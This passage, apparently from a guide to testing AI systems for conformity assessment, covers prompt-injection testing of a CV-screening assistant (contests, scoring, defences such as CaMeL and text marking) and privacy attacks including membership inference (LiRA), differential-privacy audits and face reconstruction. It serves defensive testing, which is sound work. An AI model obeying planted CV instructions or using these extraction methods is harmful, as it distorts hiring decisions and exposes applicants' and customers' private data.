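Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote planted text, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions, and tried again, and between them they succeeded at every challenge. On a selection of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, since hundreds of people could attempt each case, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on software alone.

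*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a larger public contest in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks, or about one in thirty, made an agent break its rules. But when Zou and colleagues reused a selection of the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. A system that resists most individual attempts can therefore still fail almost every time against a persistent attacker.

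A small software company can't organise a contest on that scale. It can hire a few testers with experience of prompt injection, explain the defences to them, show them the scores and pay a bonus for every success. Testers paid only a flat fee have little reason to keep going after repeated failures. The report should state how many people took part, how long they worked and what they knew. The company can then use the testers' successful texts as starting points for the next automated search.

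### Scoring the results

Software can score most of System A's forbidden outcomes from the ranking and the log of the system's actions. Barach counts an attack as successful if the model obeyed the planted text, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the clean CV, or if the applicant reached the most favourable category. The 10-point margin prevents small random changes from counting as successes. But a rise of four points could move an applicant above several others near the shortlist cutoff, so System A's provider should also count a changed shortlist as a success, and use the clean runs to allow for changes that happen by chance.

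Leaks in free text are harder to score, because somebody has to recognise that a summary contains another applicant's details. A second language model can do this, but attack programs learn to exploit whatever scores them. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing meaningful about the defence. The researchers checked their attacks by hand to exclude such cases. For System A, the tester can put a unique made-up detail in each CV, search the output for it, and then have a person read a sample of both the successes and the failures.

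A model's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its decision. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often diverged from the reasons they gave, and that an attack could make the reasons inconsistent even when the decision stayed the same. The model's summary may therefore praise an applicant's real experience even though the planted text raised the score. An inconsistent explanation is also worth recording as a failure, because the recruiter may rely on it when deciding whom to interview.

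### Checking the effect on honest applicants

The tester has to measure how the system performs with its defences on, both with and without an attack, because a filter could stop every injection by rejecting every CV. If all the CVs are clean, better-qualified applicants should still score higher. If one CV contains an injection, the attacker should get the score that their CV's visible text deserves, and the other applicants' scores should not change.

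Mu and colleagues measured the effects of two defences. Extra warnings in the prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% but increased false rejections by 12.5%. Extra training of the model reduced attacks by 15.4% and increased false rejections by 10.4%. Given these figures, an employer might reasonably prefer no defence, since far more applicants are honest than dishonest.

The small share of dishonest CVs also makes detectors hard to use. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden injections. Data Sentinel found 87 of the 100, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct, so it must have flagged over 9,000 honest applicants. The other two detectors found only seven and five, because they look for instructions and most of the injected CVs contained none.

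Detectors that compare the visible page with the extracted text did much better. The cheaper of the two that Zhang and colleagues built flagged 793 of 62,029 CVs, and they estimate that about 683 of those flags were correct. Most of the roughly 110 false alarms came from decorative text, watermarks and unusual page headers. Barach recommends sending flagged CVs to a person rather than rejecting them automatically, because unusual formatting often comes from the applicant's template. This is sensible as long as the recruiter sees the hidden passage and not just a warning.

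### Testing the system and not a stand-in

Barach's own results show how a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. He compared an unprotected screening tool with one that removed hidden text, redacted suspicious phrases and placed the CV inside markers, with a statement that nothing between the markers was an instruction. In tests on 72 documents containing attacks, every attack succeeded against the unprotected tool and none succeeded against the protected one. The markers alone also stopped every attack, but with all the filters and no markers, 16.7% still succeeded.

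But Barach replaced the language model with a short program whose rules made it obey instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside, so the zero follows from its design. He acknowledges this and warns that the real rate will be higher. Nasr and colleagues' results against Spotlighting, which also relies on marking text, suggest that it could be far higher. If a provider submits a simulation like this as its injection test, an assessor should treat it as a check of the software around the model and ask for a test with the model itself.

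The opposite mistake is to test only the model. Model developers often publish injection results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Like any developer's test report, it can't replace a test of the finished product, but it can help System A's provider choose between models. The provider should find out how many attempts the attackers had, whether the developer's filters were on, and what counted as success. A low attack success rate for an assistant that reads e-mail is weak evidence that a compliment in a CV won't change a score.

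### What a test can establish about each defence

Published results for defences vary too widely for a provider to rely on them as evidence for its own system. Roy and colleagues separated the CV from the instructions and told the model which texts had authority, and compliance with instructions planted in CVs fell from about 96% to below 6%. Mu and colleagues got only a modest improvement from warnings in the prompt. Part of the difference may come from the attacks, since Mu and colleagues also used hidden keywords and invented experience, and a model that counts these as qualifications isn't violating its instructions. Whether a provider marks text, trains the model or adds filters, a test can show that the defence lowers the success rate of certain attacks, but not that every other wording would fail.

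Restrictions in the software around the model allow a stronger conclusion. David C recommends, as a rule of thumb, that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. An applicant has no right to open personnel files or send e-mail from the employer's account, so System A shouldn't be able to do either while reading an applicant's CV.

*CaMeL*, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies this idea to assistants that need tools. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to rank applicants and send the ranking to the hiring manager. The first model writes the program before either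 model reads a CV, so an instruction in a CV can't add a step, and a rule can forbid sending applicants' data to any address taken from a CV.

An assistant using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for one without the defence. The provider also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and the design works poorly for tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents. Later in 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CaMeL, described several other architectures for different situations, so a provider need not adopt the whole design.

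No design of this kind protects the ranking. The second model still has to read the CV, and planted text could make it report ten years' experience where the CV shows two. The system would then run every step as planned and produce the wrong shortlist. For System A, restrictions can prevent forbidden messages and file access, but the provider still has to measure how often planted text changes a score.

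| Defence | What a test can establish | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text, or repeating the request | A lower success rate for the attacks tried | Cheap, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time |
| Training the model to ignore planted instructions | A lower success rate for the attacks tried | Requires access to the model, and training on known attacks may not cover new ones |
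| Filters and detectors | A lower success rate, and how many honest CVs they flag | Attackers can reword the text |
| Limits on tools and data flows, as in CaMeL | That the software blocks certain actions whatever the text says | Fewer completed tasks, and no protection for the score |
| Scoring each CV in a separate request | That the model never sees two applicants' files together | The model can't compare applicants directly |

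The last defence in the table takes few resources and suits System A well. If the model sees only one CV at a time and has no other access to the files, planted text can't make it copy another applicant's details or mark down a rival. The employer may lose little by giving up direct comparison. Roy and colleagues found that comparisons between CVs depended on the order in which the model saw them, and that numerical scores generally picked up differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions.

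To test a restriction, the tester can assume that the attack on the model has already succeeded. The tester bypasses the model, sends every forbidden request to the surrounding software, such as a command to e-mail a file to an outside address, and checks that the software refuses. This takes far fewer attempts than an injection test because ordinary software, unlike a language model, normally gives the same answer each time. The result holds only if the software has no undiscovered bugs and its permissions stay the same, so the provider should repeat the check whenever it connects a new tool.

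If planted text still changes the shortlist too often, the provider can limit the language model to extracting each applicant's qualifications and recording where each one appears in the CV. Ordinary software could then calculate the score. A planted instruction might still produce a false entry, but the recruiter could check that entry against the visible page.

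## Testing for membership inference

System B, the bank's credit-scoring model, can reveal who has borrowed from the bank. A membership inference test measures how reliably an outsider, such as a loan broker, could work that out from the scores.

### The membership game

Researchers treat the attack as a game between a referee and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it roughly as follows:

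1. The referee draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The referee tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a new one from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record and its true outcome, and can query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker says whether the record was in the training set.

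For System B, a record contains a customer's income, debts and similar details, and the outcome is whether the customer repaid. A real broker may have to guess the outcome, so the game slightly favours the attacker, which is reasonable in a security test.

For step 2, the bank should set aside a random sample of its customers before training and use them as the non-members. If it instead used rejected applicants or customers who joined after training, an attack could tell members from non-members even if the model leaked nothing, because rejected applicants are riskier than borrowers and newer customers applied in different economic conditions.

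### Why average accuracy misleads

The simplest attack uses the model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so a low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. When tested on equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training set, the attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

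However, among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good only at recognising images that had not been in the training data, so an attacker could not have used it to identify any single member with confidence.

Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of a bank's customers with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anybody. The *AUC*, another common measure, has the same weakness. It is the probability that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first attack has an AUC only slightly above 0.5.

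Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is the share of members that the attack identifies when the tester sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags only one non-member in a thousand. By this measure, the loss attack on the image classifier found 0% of members. If a provider's test report gives only accuracy or AUC, an assessor should also ask for the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

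### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

The loss attack fails because some records are easier to predict than others. A customer with a steady salary and no debts gets a confident, correct prediction whether or not the model was trained on her record. For a customer with an unusual history, a confident prediction is much stronger evidence that the record was in the training data. The attacker therefore needs to know how confident the model would be about the customer with and without her record in the training data.

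*Shadow models* provide that comparison. They are copies of the model that the tester trains on similar data, some with the customer's record and some without it. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues designed, uses them in five steps:

1. The tester draws many random training sets and trains a shadow model on each, so that half of the models have seen the customer's record.
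2. The tester reads off each model's confidence p in the customer's true outcome and converts it to s = ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The tester calculates the mean and standard deviation of s for the models that saw the record (μᵢₙ and σᵢₙ) and for those that did not (μₒᵤₜ and σₒᵤₜ).
4. The tester converts the real model's confidence in the same way and calculates how much better it fits the first curve than the second.
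5. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the customer was in the training data.

The ratio in step 4 is

Λ = N(s; μᵢₙ, σᵢₙ²) / N(s; μₒᵤₜ, σₒᵤₜ²)

where N is the height of the bell curve at s. Suppose the shadow models are typically 90% confident that a customer will repay if they have seen her record and 80% confident if they haven't. On the converted scale, these are means of 2.2 and 1.4. Let both standard deviations be 0.4. If the bank's real model is 92% confident, s is 2.4, which is half a standard deviation from the first mean and two and a half from the second. The ratio is then e³, so the result is about 20 times as likely if she was in the training data.

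The tester can reuse the same shadow models for every customer, because random halving puts each customer in the training data of about half the models. With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The earlier attacks they measured found at most 2.2% and 7.4%. Each model took six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. A credit-scoring model will often train faster than that, so training time is a poor reason to leave this test out for System B.

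An *offline* version needs less computation because it trains only the models without the record, then checks whether the real model is unusually confident about the record compared with them. Carlini and colleagues found it only slightly weaker. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found a much wider gap on CIFAR-10, where the full attack identified 10.3% of members and the offline version 3.3%. The bank should run the full version. White-box attacks would help it less, since the same paper describes them as only marginally better than attacks on the model's outputs.

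Testers usually draw all their shadow training sets from one fixed pool, which makes the leak look larger than it is. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that these sets overlap, so the models differ too little from each other. If each set contains half the pool, the measured variance may be only about half the true variance, and the two bell curves look further apart than they are. Testers can correct for this by dividing the measured variance by one minus the share of the pool in each set, but this overcorrects if much of the variation comes from random steps in training. Because the uncorrected test overstates the leak, a bank with a good uncorrected result can leave it as it is.

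If the bank shows brokers a band from A to E instead of an exact score, the tester can count how often shadow models trained with and without a customer's record put her in each band. For most customers the band will probably be the same either way. Customers close to a boundary are the ones to check, because a small rise in confidence changes their band.

### How often an accusation is right

Suppose the test finds a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. How far an attacker can trust an accusation also depends on how many of the candidates were in the data to begin with. For 100,000 candidates, the results would be:

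| Share of candidates in the training data | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Chance that an accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

The chance that an accusation is right is π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), where π is the share of candidates who are in the training data, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. A broker could be almost certain of an accusation in a town where half the residents borrow from this bank, but if the broker worked through a national list, about two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong.

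Jebreel and Sánchez argue that older studies exaggerated the danger by assuming a 50% share. Their criticism is fair, but raising the accused person's probability of being a borrower from 1% to 34% isn't harmless. They acknowledge that an attacker can still use such a result to decide whom to investigate further. The bank should report the two rates, which don't depend on the share, and then calculate that probability for the attackers it identified when it set the scope.

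Real attackers also find it hard to set the threshold, because they don't know which scores the real model gives its members and non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using only shadow models. On a well-trained CIFAR-10 model, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average, with wide variation. At that threshold, the candidates the attack identified as members were in fact members 91% of the time if 10% of all candidates were members, and 67% of the time if 1% were. A conformity assessment should still base its main result on a threshold set with full knowledge of the scores, since future attackers may do better than current ones. It should also report the result for a realistic threshold, as evidence of the likely harm.

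Membership inference works mainly because of *overfitting*, where a model learns details of its training records that don't help it with new ones. Developers have routine ways to reduce overfitting, such as stopping training earlier. Jebreel and Sánchez tested such measures on shopping records, the closest of their data sets to a bank's. The attack's true-positive rate fell from 4.5% to 0.8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the model's accuracy on new records fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. Carlini and colleagues consider these records too simple to be a reliable guide, but the image tests showed the same pattern.

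Jebreel and Sánchez also suggest a quick check that needs no attack: dividing the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records. For their ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the ratio was 71, even though accuracy was only about six percentage points lower on new images than on training images. After measures against overfitting, the ratio was 1.9. System B's provider can calculate this ratio each time it retrains the model and repeat the full test if the ratio rises sharply. Because the ratio uses averages, it can't show whether a few customers are badly exposed.

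### Customers who leak more than the average

Jälkö and colleagues cite a result from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) in which, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify a single record 99.9% of the time even though the average over all records is only 4%. System B's 5% could therefore hide a customer whom a broker would almost always identify, most likely someone with unusual finances. An average also does little to support a claim that the model is anonymous, because the data protection board's Opinion 28/2024 requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the data.

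The tester can use the same shadow models to choose which customers to examine, ranking them by how far apart their two bell curves lie and taking those at the top. One run isn't enough to identify these customers, though. Jebreel and Sánchez cite an earlier comparison of six attacks in which the lists of identified members from two runs overlapped by less than 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They found rankings more stable than lists, but the top of the ranking still changed between runs.

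The bank should therefore repeat the test with new random training sets and concentrate on customers who keep appearing near the top. It could leave those customers out of the training data, then test again in case others have become easier to identify. It should also not compare two versions of the model using a single threshold for all customers. Jälkö and colleagues show that such a threshold gives each person a different false-positive rate, which can make the less private version look better.

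### What differential privacy guarantees

Two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), determine how tightly differential privacy limits an attacker. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives the standard definition, which compares two training sets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data. For any result of training, the probability with that person's data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. A lower ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance such as 0.00001.

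The limit on membership inference follows directly. If the result in question is "the attack says this person was in the data", its probability with the person's data is the true-positive rate, and its probability without them is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ, this gives:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest chance that an accusation is right if 1% of candidates were in the data |
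|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion can raise it to about 3% at most, which is strong protection. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula allows a true-positive rate of 298%, which is no limit. (The 99.97% in the table comes from applying the same definition to the answer "not in the data".) Jebreel and Sánchez regard only values of ε up to 1 as meaningful. A model trained with ε = 8 may well resist real attacks, but the guarantee is too weak to show this, so the evidence has to come from an attack test.

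The usual method of training with differential privacy limits how much each record can change the model at every step and then adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Steinke and colleagues' image classifier was 78% accurate at ε = 8, while Jebreel and Sánchez's classifier, trained without differential privacy, was about 94% accurate on the same dataset. If System B lost nearly as much accuracy, the bank would turn down many people who would have repaid. A provider could reasonably decide against differential privacy for that reason if it reports how much accuracy the model would have lost.

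An assessor should also check what the software counts as one person's data. If it treats every loan as a separate record, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes roughly ε = 3 for a customer with three loans, and the highest possible true-positive rate for that customer rises from 0.27% to about 2%. The test file should therefore state ε, δ and whether the guarantee covers a record or a person.

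### Planted records and audits in one training run

A mathematical guarantee holds only if the software does what the proof assumes, and a programming error can break it without anyone noticing. An audit looks for such errors by attacking the model. If an attack succeeds more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. System B's true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a ratio of 50, which would require an ε of at least ln 50, or about 3.9. Before Steinke and colleagues' work, such audits usually required training the model hundreds of times.

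Their method needs only one training run. The auditor chooses a set of test records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses "in" for the records with the highest attack scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. If the training is differentially private, and leaving δ aside, each guess has at most an e^ε / (e^ε + 1) chance of being right, which is 73% for ε = 1.

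Suppose the bank claims ε = 1 and its auditor makes 200 guesses. If the claim is true, the auditor should get at most about 146 right on average, and would get more than 157 right by luck in fewer than one audit in twenty. If the auditor gets 180 right, the claim is almost certainly false, and the true ε is probably at least 1.8.

The test records can be real or invented. Invented records, often called *canaries*, can be designed to be easy for a model to memorise, for example customers with excellent finances who never repaid. But the bank would be training a live credit model on false information, and Jälkö and colleagues warn that real records may be more or less exposed than invented ones. For System B, it is better to toss the coin for a few thousand real customers. The bank loses some training data but puts nothing false into the model, and it can use the customers left out as non-members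 in its other tests.

A one-run audit can prove that a guarantee is false, but it gives only weak evidence that a model is safe. Steinke and colleagues planted 5,000 test examples in a training set of 50,000 and gave the auditor access to every step of training. For models with a proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits established only that ε was at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 respectively. An auditor who saw only the finished model got weaker results, especially when the training set contained many other records. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the method's limit is not tight in general. Researchers are still working on this, for example in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), while *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) aims to audit models without a special training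 run.

### The dispute over language models

Membership inference is much harder to test on the large language models that companies buy. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a publicly known training set. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code, so most of the attacks were barely better than guessing.

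Membership inference may be difficult on language models for two reasons. Developers usually train these models on enormous amounts of text and go through it only about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. Members and non-members also share much of their wording. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared somewhere inside it.

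Earlier studies had reported much better results, with AUCs above 0.7, but many of them used texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. When Duan and colleagues replaced the non-members in their Wikipedia test with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model had not changed, so the attack was partly detecting the age of the text, for instance from new words and topics.

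A provider can check for this mistake by trying to separate the members from the non-members without using the model. If dates, vocabulary or layout can distinguish them, the membership result is unreliable. Duan and colleagues recommend comparing the non-members' overlap with the training data to that of a randomly held-out sample.

These results left open whether the models leaked little or the attacks were weak. None of the five attacks used shadow models, because training them for a large language model is usually too expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 smaller models, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each attack.

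LiRA clearly did better than guessing, so weak attacks were part of the explanation. But when models were trained in the ordinary way, with a single pass through the data, its AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. About half of all candidates in that experiment were members. If only one in a hundred had been, an accusation based on the same evidence would be right about 2% of the time.

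In one experiment, repeated training on the same data raised the AUC from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Longer texts and texts used late in training also tended to be more exposed. The findings therefore don't show that language models are safe in general, and the models Hayes and colleagues tested were much smaller than current commercial ones.

A good membership result is also weak evidence of whether a model will reproduce its training text. Hayes and colleagues couldn't get the model to produce any of the 713 texts with meaningful probability. For the most exposed text, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The provider therefore has to test separately for memorised text. Membership tests can also miss a leak. Duan and colleagues found that changing a single token in a training text usually made the attacks classify it as a non-member,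 so a letter with one word altered would usually count as new even though it contained the same diagnosis.

### Fine-tuned models and document stores

Membership inference results for a purchased model no longer apply once a provider trains it further on its own records. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are consistently much more vulnerable, because fine-tuning uses far less data and often goes through it several times. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) is another example of active research on attacks against these models. If System A's provider fine-tunes its model on past job applications, a low AUC for the original model is no evidence about whether an attacker could tell whose applications were used.

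This test is usually feasible. The provider holds back a random half of the applications, fine-tunes on the rest, and compares the model's loss on each application before and after. An application whose loss falls far more than that of similar ones was probably in the training half. If the provider has the compute to fine-tune several copies, it can run the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). It can also try to reduce memorisation by making fewer passes through the data or by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA may help, but the provider should measure the effect on its own model.

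If a provider fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, and the service returns only text, the tester can't calculate the loss. The provider should check what the service returns before it chooses a supplier.

Many systems also look up documents in a database and add them to the model's input, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*. An attacker may be able to find out whether a particular document is in the database. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the general method: the attacker turns the document into a question and checks whether the system's answer matches the document unusually well. According to *E-MIA* (2026), the attack can work through ordinary queries even if the system never quotes a document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) claims in its title that an attacker needs only five queries.

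Strictly speaking, this isn't membership inference, because the documents aren't training data, but the harm can be just as great. Suppose System A keeps the CVs sent to all its client employers in one database. A manager could ask about a candidate with the exact career history of one of her staff and learn that he is looking for another job.

A database is much easier to test than a trained model. The provider can add a CV, ask the questions, remove the CV and ask again, as often as it likes and without retraining. It can also prevent the leak between employers by having ordinary software restrict each search to CVs that the user is entitled to see. The tester then only has to check that the restriction works. Differential privacy in training would not help, because it doesn't protect documents that the system looks up later.

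### Choosing a test, and what to accept without one

The full shadow-model test is informative if the provider has the training records, can hold some back at random and can retrain the model many times. System B meets all these conditions, so an assessor should expect LiRA results for it and should not accept a weaker test instead.

System C, the stadium's face-recognition model, needs a different version of the game. An attacker is unlikely to have the photographs used in training but can easily find others of the same people. The tester should therefore hold out all photographs of some people, rather than single photographs, and query the model with pictures that were not used in training.

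If retraining is expensive but possible, the provider can use fewer shadow models. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, going from one shadow model to eight raised the AUC by 13%, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%. They also mention RMIA, an attack that needs only one or two shadow models, although LiRA did better in their tests. If the provider can train the model only once, a one-run audit is the best substitute, as long as the provider plans it before training starts.

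A provider that buys a language model can't run a valid membership inference test on the model's original training data. An assessor should not accept a test that uses non-members dated later than the training data, since it could suggest a leak where there is none. The provider should instead ask the developer how many passes training made over the data, whether the developer removed duplicates, and whether it ran an audit with planted records. The provider can also try to extract memorised text itself. The file should record membership inference on the original data as untested and give the reason, rather than cite near-chance results on other models as proof that this one is resistant.

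## Testing for model inversion and training-data extraction

A membership inference attacker already has the record. In model inversion and training-data extraction, the attacker starts with less and tries to recover the data itself. Researchers use the word "inversion" for several attacks that work differently, so a provider should name the exact attack in its test file:

- *Attribute inference* works out a missing fact about a known person, such as a borrower's income.
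- *Class reconstruction* produces a typical example of whatever the model files under one label, such as a likeness of a named person.
- *Record reconstruction* recovers an actual training record, such as one particular photograph.
- *Extraction* gets a generative model to output text or images that it has memorised.

Attribute inference matters most for System B, the credit-scoring model, and class reconstruction matters most for System C, the stadium's face-recognition system. Training-data extraction matters for products like the letter-writing assistant that a benefits office trained on old correspondence.

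### Inferring a hidden attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker knows every fact the model uses about a person except one, along with the model's answer or the true outcome. The attacker enters each possible value of the missing fact into the model, checks how well the result matches the known answer or outcome, and gives more weight to common values. A loan broker who knows a client's debts and exact credit score could try a range of incomes and keep those that produce that score.

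Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used a model trained on survey answers from 332 people to try to infer which of them had admitted to cheating on a partner. Always guessing "no" was right 82.9% of the time. The attack was right 85.8% of the time with queries alone, and 86.4% with full access to the model. Although the gain was small, every "yes" was correct with full access, and the attack found 21.1% of the people who had admitted it. In a larger survey about pornography, the attack with full access was right less often than always guessing "no", but every "yes" was again correct. Overall accuracy is therefore as misleading here as it is for membership inference.

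An attacker may also guess correctly without using any information from the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared several attacks with imputation, which predicts the missing value from the known ones without using the target model. Attacks that could only query the model revealed little beyond what imputation could predict. In three of four settings, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

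For System B, the bank can run the attack on a few thousand customers from the training data and on the same number held out at random. It should also predict these customers' incomes from the other fields without using the credit model. If the attack is more accurate than this prediction, access to the model helps the attacker. If the attack is also more accurate on training customers than on held-out ones, the model has leaked something about the people in its training data. If it is no better on training customers, the broker has learned only a general pattern.

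### Reconstructing a face

Fredrikson and colleagues also reconstructed faces from small recognition models trained on photographs of 40 people. They used the same step-by-step search as in the door-entry example, using the gradient to decide which pixels to change. On the simplest model, a reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on average. They showed each result to paid online workers, who picked the person out of five photographs or answered that none matched. For the simplest model, 75% of the answers were correct, compared with just under 20% for random guessing.

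On larger networks, the same search can end in noise. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of reconstruction attacks on image models, show images that look random to a person although a classifier labels them with over 90% confidence. Newer attacks avoid this by searching within an image generator's outputs. The attacker trains a generator on public photographs of faces, so that it turns any list of numbers w into a realistic face G(w). The attacker then adjusts w to minimise

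−log P(y | G(w)) + λ L(w)

where P(y | G(w)) is the target model's confidence that the face shows person y, L(w) is a penalty for unrealistic images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Nearly every candidate now looks like a face, though it may be the wrong one. *DiffMI* (2025) makes such attacks cheaper by using one fixed generator for every target, with no retraining.

These attacks rarely recover an actual photograph. Wen and colleagues ran ten attacks on image classifiers, and none reproduced the training images exactly. As the training set grew, the reconstructions resembled a smaller share of it, which suggests that the attacks mostly pick up general features. An attacker who has two versions of a model may learn more, because some attacks compare the two to reconstruct the records added in between. If System C's provider adds only a few people with each update, its tests should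 include this attack, since a thief could copy the software before and after an update.

### Running the test on System C

The tester has the software as shipped, full access to the model, and the training photographs, which are needed only for scoring. The test has five steps:

1. Check whether the shipped model still has a separate output for each named person in the training set. Many face systems need these outputs only during training. If the provider has removed them, an attacker who knows only a name has no confidence score to increase, and the tester can concentrate on stored templates.
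2. Choose a random sample of people from the training set, for example 200.
3. Obtain a generator trained on public photographs that show none of them.
4. Run at least two different attacks on each person. If an attack produces many candidates, select the best without looking at the real photographs, since an attacker could not do so.
5. Compare the selected images with real photographs of the target.

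An attack's success can depend heavily on the generator it uses. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that succeeded 34.46% of the time with a generator trained on ordinary photographs and 1.56% of the time with one trained on portraits from works of art. Another attack's success rate rose from 48.47% to 73.73% when the generator's photographs came from the same collection as the private training photographs, though they showed different people. System C's tester should use a generator trained on public photographs similar to the system's training set in pose, lighting and quality, because a low success rate with a badly matched generator is weak evidence of safety.

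### Scoring the likeness

Researchers usually score reconstructions with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs, and count the attack as successful if that classifier recognises the target. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) explains that the attacked model can't do the scoring because a reconstruction may be a meaningless pattern that the model happens to classify as the target.

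Ho and colleagues found that a second classifier often makes the same mistake. One such classifier recognised the target in 89.04% of the reconstructions that did not look like the target. Given ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a randomly chosen name, it matched the name only 0.94% of the time. The false reconstructions behave like adversarial examples, which can fool several models trained on the same data for the same task.

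As a replacement, Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. They gave it each reconstruction beside four real photographs and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They re-scored 27 combinations of attack, model and data. Under the new method, the success rate fell from 91.39% to 28.37% in one combination and stayed below 80% in all 27.

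The scoring method also changes which defence looks best. These are some of the results for one face-recognition model:

| Defence | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| Keeping the early layers as trained on public images | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| Removing some shortcuts between layers | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| Altering the training labels | 16.56% | 10.54% |

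A provider using the usual score to choose between the second and third rows would prefer to keep the early layers fixed, but removing the shortcuts protects people better by Gemini's score.

The new judge makes errors too, accepting 22.88% of the reconstructions that people had rejected in a set of 215, so it may still overstate the leak. In another comparison with human judgement, its false-positive rate was 15.13%, and the second classifier's was 43.70%. Ho and colleagues report much higher error rates for the second classifier elsewhere, up to 99%, but they calculated these by treating Gemini's verdict as correct. The usual score is clearly inflated, but perhaps by less than those rates suggest.

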